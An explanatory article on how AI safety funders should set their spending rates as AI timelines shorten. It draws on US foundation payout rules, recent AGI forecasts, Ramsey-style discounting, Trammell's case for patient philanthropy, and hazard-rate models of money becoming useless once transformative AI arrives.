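# How Fast AI Safety Funders Should Spend as AI Timelines Change

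## What is a philanthropic spending rate, and why do AI timelines matter to it?

A philanthropic spending rate is the share of its capital that a fund gives away in a year. A fund with $10 billion that gives away $500 million has a spending rate of 5%. The money it holds back stays invested and normally grows, so spending less now leaves more for later grants. All donors have to choose between giving now and giving later, but the choice is unusually hard for people who fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Many of them think that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within a few years, and they disagree about how much a dollar will help their cause after that.

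Suppose a $10 billion fund earns 7% a year after inflation and pays its grants at the end of each year. The owner might spend only the returns, spend 5% of the capital every year, or give everything away in ten equal yearly payments.

| Schedule | Grants in year 1 | Total grants after 5 years | Capital left after 5 years | Total grants after 10 years | Capital left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
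| Spend only the returns | $0.7bn | $3.5bn | $10.0bn | $7.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Spend 5% a year | $0.5bn | $2.6bn | $11.0bn | $5.5bn | $12.2bn |
| Spend everything in ten years | $1.4bn | $7.1bn | $5.8bn | $14.2bn | nothing |

A perpetual endowment is a fund that spends no more than its returns, so it can last indefinitely. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats spending the returns as the default strategy and compares other schedules with it. The ten-year schedule is a spend-down, a plan to give away all the capital by a chosen date or event. Whether a fund can spend 5% a year indefinitely depends on market returns. At a 7% return the fund grows by 2% a year, while at a 4% return it slowly shrinks.

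The ten-year fund gives twice as much over its decade as the returns-only fund does in the same period, and then stops. The returns-only fund doesn't overtake it in total grants until year 21, which is 2047 for a fund that starts in 2027. The owner of a returns-only fund is therefore betting that there will still be work worth funding in the late 2040s.

Most funders set a funding bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness a grant must reach, and pay for whatever meets it, rather than choosing a spending rate directly. For a given set of proposals, the bar determines the rate, because a lower bar means more grants and so more spending. If a funder thinks its weakest grant today does more good per dollar than the weakest grant it expects to make in 2035, its bar is too high now.

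Published rates can also differ because some count commitments and others count disbursements. A commitment is money that a funder promises in a grant decision, and a disbursement is money that it pays out. A funder that approves a $300 million grant over three years commits $300 million in the first year and disburses perhaps $100 million. A fast-growing funder therefore commits more than it disburses, while one that is winding down continues to make payments after its last grant decision.

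### The legal minimum, and who escapes it

American law requires private foundations, but not public charities, to spend about 5% of their endowment on charitable purposes each year. A private foundation draws its revenue from just a few sources, often a single family, whereas a public charity draws support from a broad section of the public, as Galle (2016) explains in the law review article *Pay It Forward?*. Without a minimum, a foundation could take in gifts, invest them and never spend anything on charity, according to the Council on Foundations in *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*.

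The 5% applies to the market value of the assets the foundation doesn't use directly for charity, minus the debt it took on to buy them, according to section 4942 of the tax code as reproduced by Tax Notes. The foundation then subtracts certain taxes. For the $10 billion fund above, the minimum is a little under $500 million a year. Reasonable administrative costs count towards the minimum along with grants, so a foundation that only just complies gives away less than 5%. A foundation that falls short owes an excise tax.

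A foundation may set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects, and it may carry any payout above the required minimum forward for five years, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. If the $10 billion fund pays out $900 million in its first year, it can count the extra $400 million or so against later minimums. A foundation can therefore front-load its giving, which means giving more in the early years than it would if it spread the money evenly.

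The payout rule doesn't apply to a good deal of philanthropic money. According to an IRS guide, section 4942 exempts operating foundations, which mainly run their own charitable programmes. It also doesn't cover public charities or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account that a sponsoring nonprofit manages. The donor pays money in, takes the full tax deduction at once, and later advises the sponsor on which charities should receive it. Galle points out that many sponsors qualify as public charities, and that sponsors have every reason to follow the advice because donors would otherwise stop contributing. A donor-advised fund therefore works much like a small foundation with no minimum payout. Payout rules also don't apply to wealth that a billionaire has promised to charity but still owns.

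Galle argues more broadly that donors and legislators have tilted the system towards waiting. The founding documents of nearly all foundations limit yearly spending to a small part of the original gift. The donor's tax deduction is the same whether the foundation spends the money this year or in a century. As of 2016, the law in more than a dozen states presumed that managers had failed in their duty if they spent more than about 7% of assets in a year, half the opening rate of the ten-year schedule above. Galle accepts one good reason to save, a future time of great need, but adds that a fund saving for that reason must be free to spend heavily when the need comes. Some AI safety donors see the next few years as roughly such a time.

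### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, researches and recommends grants across many causes and runs one of the main AI safety programmes. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds that make grants on AI and other global risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through a panel of recommenders who each judge the applications. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, so its capital rises and falls with the success of AI. Much of the money behind Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund belongs to living donors who have not yet put it into any foundation. The 5% rule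 matters little for these donors, and beliefs about AI have more influence on how fast they spend.

### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out how uncertain the forecast is. When Cook and Corlouer built their model in October 2022, they looked up the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work). The median was 2040, but the forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that AGI would come by 2030 and a one-in-four chance that it would come after 2072. A funder that planned only for 2040 would have been badly wrong in about half of those futures, with most of its money unspent if AGI came by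 2030 and none left if it came after 2072.

The date AGI arrives matters because money might stop being useful afterwards. If an AI system that nobody controls takes over, or someone solves the safety problem for good, a safety grant made the following year achieves nothing. Cook and Corlouer assume roughly this in their model. Their funder maximises the probability that AGI goes well, and capital left over afterwards counts for nothing, though they concede that a donor might value it somewhat.

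A milder possibility is that money remains useful but buys less. As AI becomes more important, more companies and governments get involved, and a philanthropist who wants a say in how developers behave has to outbid or out-argue more of them. Cook and Corlouer's model includes this effect by making influence steadily more expensive.

Money could also become more useful as AI improves. If AI systems can do safety research themselves, a dollar may buy far more of it than it does today, which would benefit donors who have saved some capital. Cook and Corlouer allow for a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can quickly spend what remains. Both could happen. Money might become more useful than ever in the last year before some threshold and worthless in the year after it, so a donor who saved for that last year could lose the benefit by spending a few months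 late.

### How far the forecasts have moved

By the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median for the same AGI question was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. A donor who started a ten-year spend-down in October 2022 and believed the forecast at the time would have put the chance of AGI arriving before the last payment between 25% and 50%. A donor who starts one at the end of 2026 and believes the newer forecast should put that chance at about 75%, so a ten-year schedule now looks rather slow, though it looked hasty in 2022.

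The median moved back and forth on its way from one date to the other. By February 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) already showed April 2030. A year later, a copy stored by the Longterm Wiki showed April 2033, and the median then moved earlier again. A funder that reset its budget at each of those readings would have sped up its spending, slowed it down and sped it up again in under two years.

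The sharpest recent change in AI timelines came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, the same three reported only slightly shorter timelines in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would choose such an AI over the world's best human research team working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

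The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical speed, mostly because of AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Although the group publishes its reasoning and revises it every quarter, its timelines still moved by a year or more in a single update.

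Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, also now expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence next year as the baseline rather than a possibility.

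Some people still expect much longer timelines. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would make the even-odds date later than 2050.

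Judging by one of its short-range forecasts, the panel may have been too cautious about the pace of AI progress. The experts' median guess was that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open. Still, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years and that none was especially reliable.

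Part of the spread comes from people forecasting different events. The survey forecasts are for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A superhuman AI researcher doesn't need that breadth, so it could arrive in 2027 and full automation in 2040 without either forecast being wrong. Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed when they discussed the same event, but by less than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

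Mowshowitz lists other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. This is probably the date that matters most to a funder, but none of the forecasts above is for that date. It could come well before full automation. The funder also has to act some years before it, because many grants work slowly. For example, a doctoral student who starts on a fellowship in 2027 will finish in about 2031 or 2032, after the current Metaculus median for AGI.

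## Why might a patient philanthropist invest now and give later?

A patient philanthropist is a donor who values good done later as much, or nearly as much, as the same good done now. The obvious reason to wait is that invested money grows. At 7% a year after inflation, roughly what the US stock market earned over the past century, a fund doubles about every ten years. But money does no good if it is never given, so the donor needs a rule for how much to release each year. Economists usually start from Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which sets out a model of how much a nation should save.

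### The Ramsey spending rate

The model has three parameters. The return, r, is the yearly growth rate of invested capital after inflation. The discount rate, δ, is the yearly rate at which later spending loses value because, for example, someone might seize the fund or humanity might die out. Curvature, η, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as yearly spending rises. If spending doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves when η = 1 and falls to a quarter when η = 2. This basic version leaves out the arrival of transformative AI. If money became useless after that arrival, a fuller version would add its yearly probability to δ.

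Suppose the funder moves one dollar of spending from this year to next year. This year it gives up c₀^(−η), the value of an extra dollar when yearly spending is c₀. Next year it has 1 + r dollars, each worth c₁^(−η), and it marks them down by 1 + δ. If the gain and the loss differed, the funder could do better by moving more money one way or the other, so on the best schedule they are equal:

c₀^(−η) = c₁^(−η) × (1 + r)/(1 + δ)

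For small rates, this means spending should grow by (r − δ)/η a year. A funder that spends a constant share x of its capital has capital that grows at r − x, and its spending grows at the same pace. Setting r − x equal to (r − δ)/η gives the best spending rate:

x = (rη − r + δ)/η

With a 5% return and a 1% discount rate, the best spending rate is 1% when η = 1 and 3% when η = 2. A $10 billion fund would give $100 million in its first year at the 1% rate and $300 million at the 3% rate. Its yearly grants would then grow by 4% a year at the 1% rate and by 2% at the 3% rate, so the smaller grants would take about 55 years to catch up.

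| Curvature and discount rate | 3% return | 5% return | 7% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, δ = 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| η = 1, δ = 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| η = 2, δ = 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| η = 2, δ = 3% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

A higher investment return is a reason to save, because each saved dollar grows more. It's also a reason to spend now, because the fund will be richer later and will get less out of each extra dollar. When η = 1, meaning returns to spending are logarithmic, these two effects cancel exactly, and the best spending rate is δ whatever the investment return. When η is above 1, the second effect is larger, so a funder with better investments should spend a larger share of its fund. When η is very high, the funder wants to spend nearly the same amount every year, so it spends roughly its investment returns, as a perpetual endowment does.

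The spending rate is positive only if the discount rate δ is greater than r(1 − η), where r is the return. When η is 1 or more, any positive δ is enough. If η = 0.5 and the return is 5%, δ has to exceed 2.5%. Below that there is no best schedule, because the funder could always do better by giving a bit later than planned.

### Why impatient co-funders strengthen the case

The formula suits a funder who pays for a whole field alone or can agree on a schedule with the other funders. Philip Trammell, then an economics researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that if the other funders are impatient, a patient one should often wait much longer than under the formula's schedule.

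Phil Trammell gave the basic argument for waiting in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Suppose people will be richer next year, so improving their lives by a given amount will cost 4% more, but the interest rate is 6%. The 2% difference exists because people want good things sooner and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who doesn't share this impatience can do about 2% more good by waiting a year, and the gain compounds. Trammell uses land as an example. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys the land and sells the lease pays only about 10% of the price for all use of the land after the lease ends.

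Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, then considers other funders of the same public good, which benefits all the funders who care about it, whoever pays. AI safety research is a public good in this sense. In an invented example, two funders support one research field, with $1 billion each, a 5% return and η = 1. The patient funder's discount rate is 1% and the impatient funder's is 5%.

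If the patient funder controlled both funds, it would spend 1% of the $2 billion, or $20 million, each year. But the impatient funder already spends 5% of its own $1 billion, or $50 million. The patient funder thinks the field has too much money now and will have too little later, so it should give nothing this year. It should keep investing until it has $4 billion, which takes about 28 years, because $50 million is then 1% of the combined capital.

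This assumes that the impatient funder ignores its partner. If it instead expects the patient funder to cover the later years, it can spend faster. Suppose both funders fix their schedules at the start, each choosing the best response to the other's. The impatient funder then spends $60 million a year and runs out after about 36 years. The patient funder has $6 billion by then and pays for everything afterwards.

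Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds the same split in the simplest versions of the game, with patient funders spending nothing early on and impatient ones spending nothing later. The less patient side has a first-mover advantage because it can spend freely and leave later funding to the patient side. When funders can react to each other as they go, the game has many equilibria (combinations of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own), and in some of them the funders time their giving efficiently. A patient funder may therefore invest everything for decades, but the theory doesn't show that it always will.

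The relative gain from acting patiently grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the field's money shrinks towards zero. So the argument applies most strongly to a small donor in a field full of impatient ones. By the same reasoning, a small donor who thinks the rest of the field spends too slowly should give everything away now.

Trammell says a patient funder should spend in two cases. The first is when patient funders hold so much of the field's capital that the field spends too slowly, which happens after 28 or 36 years in the example. The second is when a brief opportunity would do more lasting good than the money could do after decades of compound growth. He told Wiblin and colleagues that COVID-19 probably didn't qualify, because most of the harm would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors were willing to fund the response to that kind of crisis.

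In reply to a listener in the forum thread *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current...*, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient funder with one equally rich partner of ordinary impatience should wait about 50 years before giving. For a goal as broad as raising human consumption, the wait might be a thousand years, because the fund would first have to own a large fraction of the world's wealth. He conceded that such a fund would probably never reach that point. Waiting would still maximise expected welfare, but a donor would have to be very comfortable with expected values to accept those odds.

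Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people today and they earn 7% a year on it, they or their heirs will have $8.68 trillion in 2126, the same amount the donor's foundation would have had. If they would rather spend it sooner, that is arguably their choice. Trammell answers that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants together, which means being more patient than the people alive today would like. This disagreement is ethical, so better economics won't settle it. The objection matters less for AI safety research, which has no obvious recipient who could invest the money on behalf of everyone who benefits.

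### Estimating the discount rate

With logarithmic returns, the answer for a lone funder depends only on δ. In 2020 the researcher Michael Dickens tried to estimate each component of δ, and he described his answers as extremely preliminary guesses.

| Reason to discount | Dickens's yearly estimate |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| Expropriation (a government takes everything) | 0% to 0.05% |
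| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% |
| Value drift in an individual | 10% |
| Giving opportunities getting worse or better | −10% to 10% |

The estimate for expropriation has the best data. In a dataset of investment returns from 23 major countries, only Russia and China seized investors' assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018. Weighted by market size, that is a rate of 0.05% a year. Value drift means that the people in charge of the money stop sharing the donor's aims. The 0.5% estimate for institutions comes mostly from Trammell, who took what he called a cursory look at foundations and religious orders of the past thousand years and found that they tended to last about 200 years before drifting. The 10% estimate for individuals comes from surveys of people in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with donations and careers. One of those surveys found less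 drift among the wealthy.

Dickens put an institution's total discount rate, δ, at 0.5% to 2.3%, which leaves out changes in opportunities but includes the chance that superintelligent AI makes money useless. His upper figure looks too low, since the upper ends of his own entries add up to about 3.75%, including 3% for AI. On his published range, a $10 billion fund with logarithmic returns would spend $50 million to $230 million a year, less than half of what American law would require if it were a private foundation. If returns diminish faster (η = 2) and investments earn 5%, the fund would spend 2.75% to 3.65% a year, so a funder that is unsure about δ should be at least as concerned about η.

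The last row of the table could outweigh all the others. If opportunities get worse by 10% a year, a fund with logarithmic returns should spend more than 10% of its capital each year. If they improve by 10% a year, δ becomes negative and the formula doesn't give a spending rate.

The discount rate may also change over time. If a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction persisted, humanity would have about a one in 500 million chance of surviving another 10,000 years. Someone who believes the risk is that high today must expect it to fall, unless they think extinction is almost certain. Dickens shows that a funder facing a falling discount rate should spend a larger share early and a smaller one later. He also notes that his version of the model breaks down for donors whose main aim is to reduce extinction risk. The formula treats that risk as fixed, while AI safety grants are meant to lower it.

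### How much does the schedule matter?

Irlam (2017), in *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, used stochastic dynamic programming to find how much a donor should spend each year. The method works backwards from the final year, when the donor gives away whatever is left, so the value of any amount of wealth in that year is known. The program then steps back a year and tries different levels of spending for each level of wealth. For each combination, it adds the good done that year to the average value of what remains across a range of possible market returns. It keeps the best spending level for each level of wealth and repeats the process until it reaches the present.

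Irlam models a 25-year-old donor who has $200,000 for charity and invests it in volatile stocks with an average return of 6.5%. The model includes the donor's chance of dying each year, gains in knowledge about where to give, and $100,000 a year of giving by other people. With a 3% discount rate, the donor should give mostly late in life, and the best schedule does 29% more good than giving a nearly constant amount each year. With a 10% discount rate, the donor should give earlier, and the advantage falls to 19%.

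These gains are worth having, but Irlam calls spending strategies "only moderately important". Choosing those stocks over a cautious mix of stocks and bonds raised the good done by 29% to 101%. The gains from spending strategies are also measured against spending a steady dollar amount, so they don't show how much a fund would lose by spending a constant share of its capital at slightly the wrong rate. A foundation with no set lifespan and a large share of its field might see quite different gains.

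As a rule of thumb, a donor should give early to causes whose discount rate is higher than the average investment return and late to the others, though Irlam admits that the discount rate is often hard to determine. Irlam thinks the rate for AI safety started out negative, when the field was too young to use money well, and will rise as the time left to act runs short.

### Would the money survive?

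Funds that tried to wait for a very long time have a poor record. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a couple of centuries, but as Trammell recalled it to Wiblin and colleagues, Philadelphia seems to have spent its share after about a hundred years and Boston put its share into low-return municipal bonds. Another American, named Holdeen, left a trust to pay out to future Holdeens in a thousand years, but his children sued and won the money, partly by arguing that the trust would take over the world. Family trusts in general have done badly. A fund that lasts can also outgrow its purpose. ScotsCare, a centuries-old charity for poor Scots in London, may by now have more money than the poor Scots there need.

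Trammell replies that the failures aren't independent. When a conqueror seizes every religious endowment in a region, thousands of funds close at once, but this is closer to one piece of bad luck than to thousands. He also argues that uncertainty about the rate of loss favours waiting. If a fund faces a constant yearly risk that is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it has about a 51% chance of lasting 200 years, compared with 13% for a fund with a known yearly risk of 1%.

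He makes the same argument about investment returns, since a 50% chance of earning 10% a year for a century is worth far more in expected dollars than a certain 5%. Lempel, one of the interviewers, pointed out that a fund that did so well would be enormous, so its last dollar might not do much good. The argument doesn't apply to a lone funder whose impact grows with the logarithm of its spending, because the investment return doesn't affect its best spending rate. It still applies to a donor too small to change how much good the next dollar does in its field.

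How a donor should account for the risk of losing the money depends on whether it sits in many funds or one. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* suggests that a donor with a 1% yearly chance of losing the money should assume a return of 4.2% instead of 5.2%. That is right for a cause whose money is spread across many separate funds, about 1% of which fail each year. For a single fund that might lose everything at once, the 1% should be added to δ instead. If r = 5%, δ = 1% and η = 2 before accounting for this risk, the risk lowers the best spending rate from 3% to 2.5% for the many funds but raises it to 3.5% for the single fund. There are few large AI safety donors, so the single fund probably describes their position better.

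Trammell accepts that the case for waiting fails if the yearly risk of losing the money or the mission is greater than the impatience built into interest rates. If that impatience is worth about 2% a year, an institution with a 0.5% yearly risk passes the test, but a person with a 10% risk doesn't. This is a problem for billionaires who plan to give later but keep the money in their own names. They could lower the risk by moving the money into a foundation now, even if the foundation waits to spend it.

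### Is now a special time to give?

Trammell thinks we should expect our successors to know better than us, just as we know more than a donor in 1826, who couldn't have paid for insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria and didn't know about germs. Dickens looked at estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and found some evidence of improvement. The cost of doing as much good as saving one life through GiveWell's best charity fell from $2,066 in 2012 to $443 in 2019, after inflation, or about a fifth each year. Part of this fall came from cheaper deworming programmes, though, and those may only have become cheaper because donors paid for them to operate. A funder that waits for a field to learn therefore depends on others to pay for the work that teaches it.

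Irlam modelled two kinds of learning separately. Donations came later in the model when knowledge grew whether or not the donor gave, with gains starting at 30% a year and then shrinking. Knowledge gained only by making grants hardly changed the timing, even when it could make later grants four times as effective.

Some grants also work like investments. A donor who recruits other donors or trains researchers may increase a field's future resources faster than investing in the stock market would, and Trammell counts this as a form of saving. He cautions that it isn't saving if the new recruits spend everything at once, and that the donor should subtract whatever good the recruits would have done anyway.

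Perhaps the hardest objection to waiting is that the present could be unusually influential. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live at the hinge of history, because what we do in the next few centuries could decide whether humanity survives. William MacAskill was sceptical in 2019. He argued that if humanity might last a million centuries, the starting odds that ours is the most important are one in a million, and that we are probably biased in favour of our own time. Critics replied that early centuries should get far better odds, because they shape later ones and a catastrophe early on would prevent later ones from happening at all. By 2026 MacAskill was giving a different reason for waiting, which was that money might do much more during an intelligence explosion.

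Trammell thinks this debate is mostly irrelevant to when a donor should give. Even if the next 400 years were all equally important, a donor should save for most of them and spend a much larger fund near the end. Spending now is justified only if a dollar does more good now than the larger sum it would grow into would do later. At a 5% return, a fund doubles in about 14 years, so a small donor should give in 2026 rather than 2040 only if a dollar does at least twice as much good in 2026.

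Trammell also argues that danger alone isn't enough reason to give sooner. If everyone knew the world had a 1% chance of ending each year, lenders would demand about 1% more interest, which would roughly compensate a patient investor for the risk. This depends on interest rates reflecting the danger. Trammell doubts that they rose much during the Cuban missile crisis, and he agrees that a donor who sees a risk that isn't reflected in interest rates may have good reason to spend more.

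Not everyone who cares mainly about the distant future accepts his conclusion. *Patient vs urgent longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his argument doesn't directly apply to giving aimed at the long-term future. It tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent donors spend rather than save at the current margin, though it finds the case for saving slightly stronger for urgent donors. Saving can make sense for them because a donor who expects the critical moment in ten years has a definite date to save for.

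## How does a shorter timeline change the best spending rate in simple models?

The Ramsey formula in the last section doesn't include AI. The simplest way to add it is to assume that money becomes worthless when transformative AI arrives, and that the yearly chance of arrival, given that it hasn't happened yet, is a constant h, known as the hazard rate. A dollar held until next year then loses value at the rate δ, as before, and also runs the risk h that AI arrives before the funder can spend it. The funder therefore replaces δ with δ + h:

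x = (rη − r + δ + h)/η

Economists already use this step to model retirement. Menahem Yaari showed in the 1960s that a retiree with no heirs should add the yearly risk of dying to the discount rate, as Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012) explain in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*. In the funder's model, the yearly chance that AI arrives replaces the risk of dying.

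People usually give their timelines as a median, which the funder has to convert to a hazard rate. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht). That chance is one half at the median, so h is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the number of years until the median. Michael Dickens made much the same conversion in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, when the Metaculus median for AGI was 2043, and got 2.97% a year. The more recent median of November 2030 is a little under four years from the end of 2026, which makes h about 18% a year.

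With a 5% return and a 1% discount rate, the formula gives these spending rates:

| Median time to arrival | Hazard rate h | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 18 years | 3.9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| 7 years | 9.9% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| 3 years | 23.1% | 43% | 24% | 15% |

A funder needs to know its curvature, η, quite well if its median timeline is 3 years, but hardly at all if it is 18 years. Rewriting the formula as x = r + (δ + h − r)/η shows why. The part in brackets is what a saved dollar loses each year to δ and h, minus what it earns. At 18 years, δ + h is 4.9%, almost the same as the 5% return, so the funder has little reason to move spending earlier or later. It spends its returns and keeps its capital level. Curvature affects only how far the funder moves money towards better years, so it hardly matters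 when all years are about equally good.

With a 3-year median, waiting costs 19% a year. At η = 0.5, an extra dollar is still worth a good deal in a year of heavy spending, so the funder spends quickly. At η = 2, heavy spending soon leaves only poor grants, so the funder spreads its money out even though it may never get to spend some of it. Retirees in Huang and colleagues' model also spend more slowly when η is higher. A 65-year-old with $100 and a 2.5% return spends $4.61 in the first year if η = 4 but only $4.12 if η = 8.

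These are rates at a given moment, and a fund that spends this fast shrinks during the year. A $10 billion fund with a 3-year median would pay out about $3.6 billion, $2.2 billion or $1.4 billion in its first year, depending on η. At the 24% rate, it would still have 56% of its starting capital after three years. One reason to hold that much at the median date is that a constant hazard rate implies a one-in-four chance that AI takes more than six years.

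### When the yearly chance isn't constant

Few people's timelines have a constant hazard rate. For a funder starting at the end of 2026, the recent Metaculus forecast for AGI implies a hazard rate of about 24% a year until March 2028, 15% from then until the median in November 2030, and 12% from then until October 2036. Under this forecast, a funder who reaches 2031 without seeing AGI should think it less likely to arrive within the next year than they did in 2026.

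In the retirement model with logarithmic returns, the best annual spending is the funder's capital divided by the number of years it expects to have before arrival, with later years discounted by δ. This rule works for any pattern of risk. The funder should start by spending about 16% of its capital a year if the hazard rate stays at 12% after 2036, or about 12% if the hazard rate drops to 5%. The constant-hazard formula with the same median gives 19%, so a funder that knows only its median arrival date may spend too fast.

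Forecasts also change unpredictably, which Huang and colleagues studied too. They compared two retirees who give themselves the same odds today of reaching each age, only one of whom expects news about their health to change those odds later. With logarithmic returns (η = 1), both should spend the same amount at the start. When η is above 1, the retiree who expects news should spend at least as much as the other, because they can cut back later if they turn out to be healthy. The differences were small in the paper's examples, though AI timelines have recently changed more abruptly than most people's health. So if η is 1 or more, the prospect of better forecasts is not a reason for funders to spend less now.

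The assumption that money becomes worthless matters more. Dickens argued in the discount-rate essay that AGI should count towards δ only to the extent that it leads to extinction or makes goods so abundant that money has no use. If a funder thinks there is a 50% chance of one of these outcomes, and otherwise expects money to be as useful as before, it should halve h. With a 3-year median and η = 1, its spending rate falls from 24% to about 13%.

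### Value that flows and value that pays off at arrival

The formula also assumes that a grant does good when the funder spends the money. Grants for malaria nets work roughly like this, since the children who sleep under the nets this year benefit whatever happens later. Safety research may be different, because a method for controlling a very capable AI system might be worth almost nothing until someone builds such a system. The benefit then depends on whether enough research has been done by that day.

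Suppose all that matters is how much research has been done when AI arrives, and the funder can turn any sum into research immediately. Research bought today will still be there whenever AI arrives. Waiting a year lets the funder buy 5% more research, but with a risk δ + h of being too late. When δ + h is greater than the 5% return, the funder should spend the whole fund at once, because the same comparison applies to every dollar. With a 3-year median, these assumptions change the best schedule from spending 24% a year to spending everything immediately.

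If the funder knew the exact date, it should invest everything until just before then and then spend it all, because research bought earlier would be no more useful and spending earlier would give up investment growth.

Neither schedule is realistic, because no funder can quickly turn billions of dollars into research. Researchers need training and studies build on earlier ones, so money spent in a hurry buys less. This favours spreading grants over several years, and Cook and Corlouer include such limits in their model, which maximises the chance that AGI goes well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about when AI developers should pause to do safety work, notes two advantages of later research: stronger models can make it more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date. But waiting for those gains leaves people without protection from earlier dangers.

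In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered a funder whose work pays off when AI arrives, at an unknown date. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, x, done before the solution is needed. The value of an extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/x. If AI comes early, there will have been less time for safety work, so each extra unit will be worth more. People working now are also the only ones who can help with early arrival, since people in the future can help only if AI comes late.

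He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival was about 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total. They also judged current work 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the late one. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late arrival.

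In Cotton-Barratt's other model, work done today attracts more work later, so a 1% boost to a field remains a 1% boost for as long as the field grows. This assumption reversed the result, making work aimed at late AI arrival about 50% more valuable than work aimed at early arrival. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models, and people's guesses varied enough that one person's numbers could reverse the conclusion drawn from another's.

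His early period runs to 2035, and AGI is more likely than not to arrive by then, according to the recent Metaculus forecast. That strengthens the case for early work in both models, though the other guesses are out of date too. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes an argument closer to Cotton-Barratt's growth model. A longer timeline gives funders more time to build up resources before the critical period, so a dollar might do more good in those futures. A funder should multiply the probability of each timeline by how much it could achieve there, and a shorter median changes only the probabilities.

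### Dickens's 2021 model

Michael Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021) is an early model of AI timelines and giving in which donors receive their payoff when AGI arrives. It assumes that all AI safety donors act together and decide once a decade how much to spend on research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and they get value equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital. Otherwise, everyone dies.

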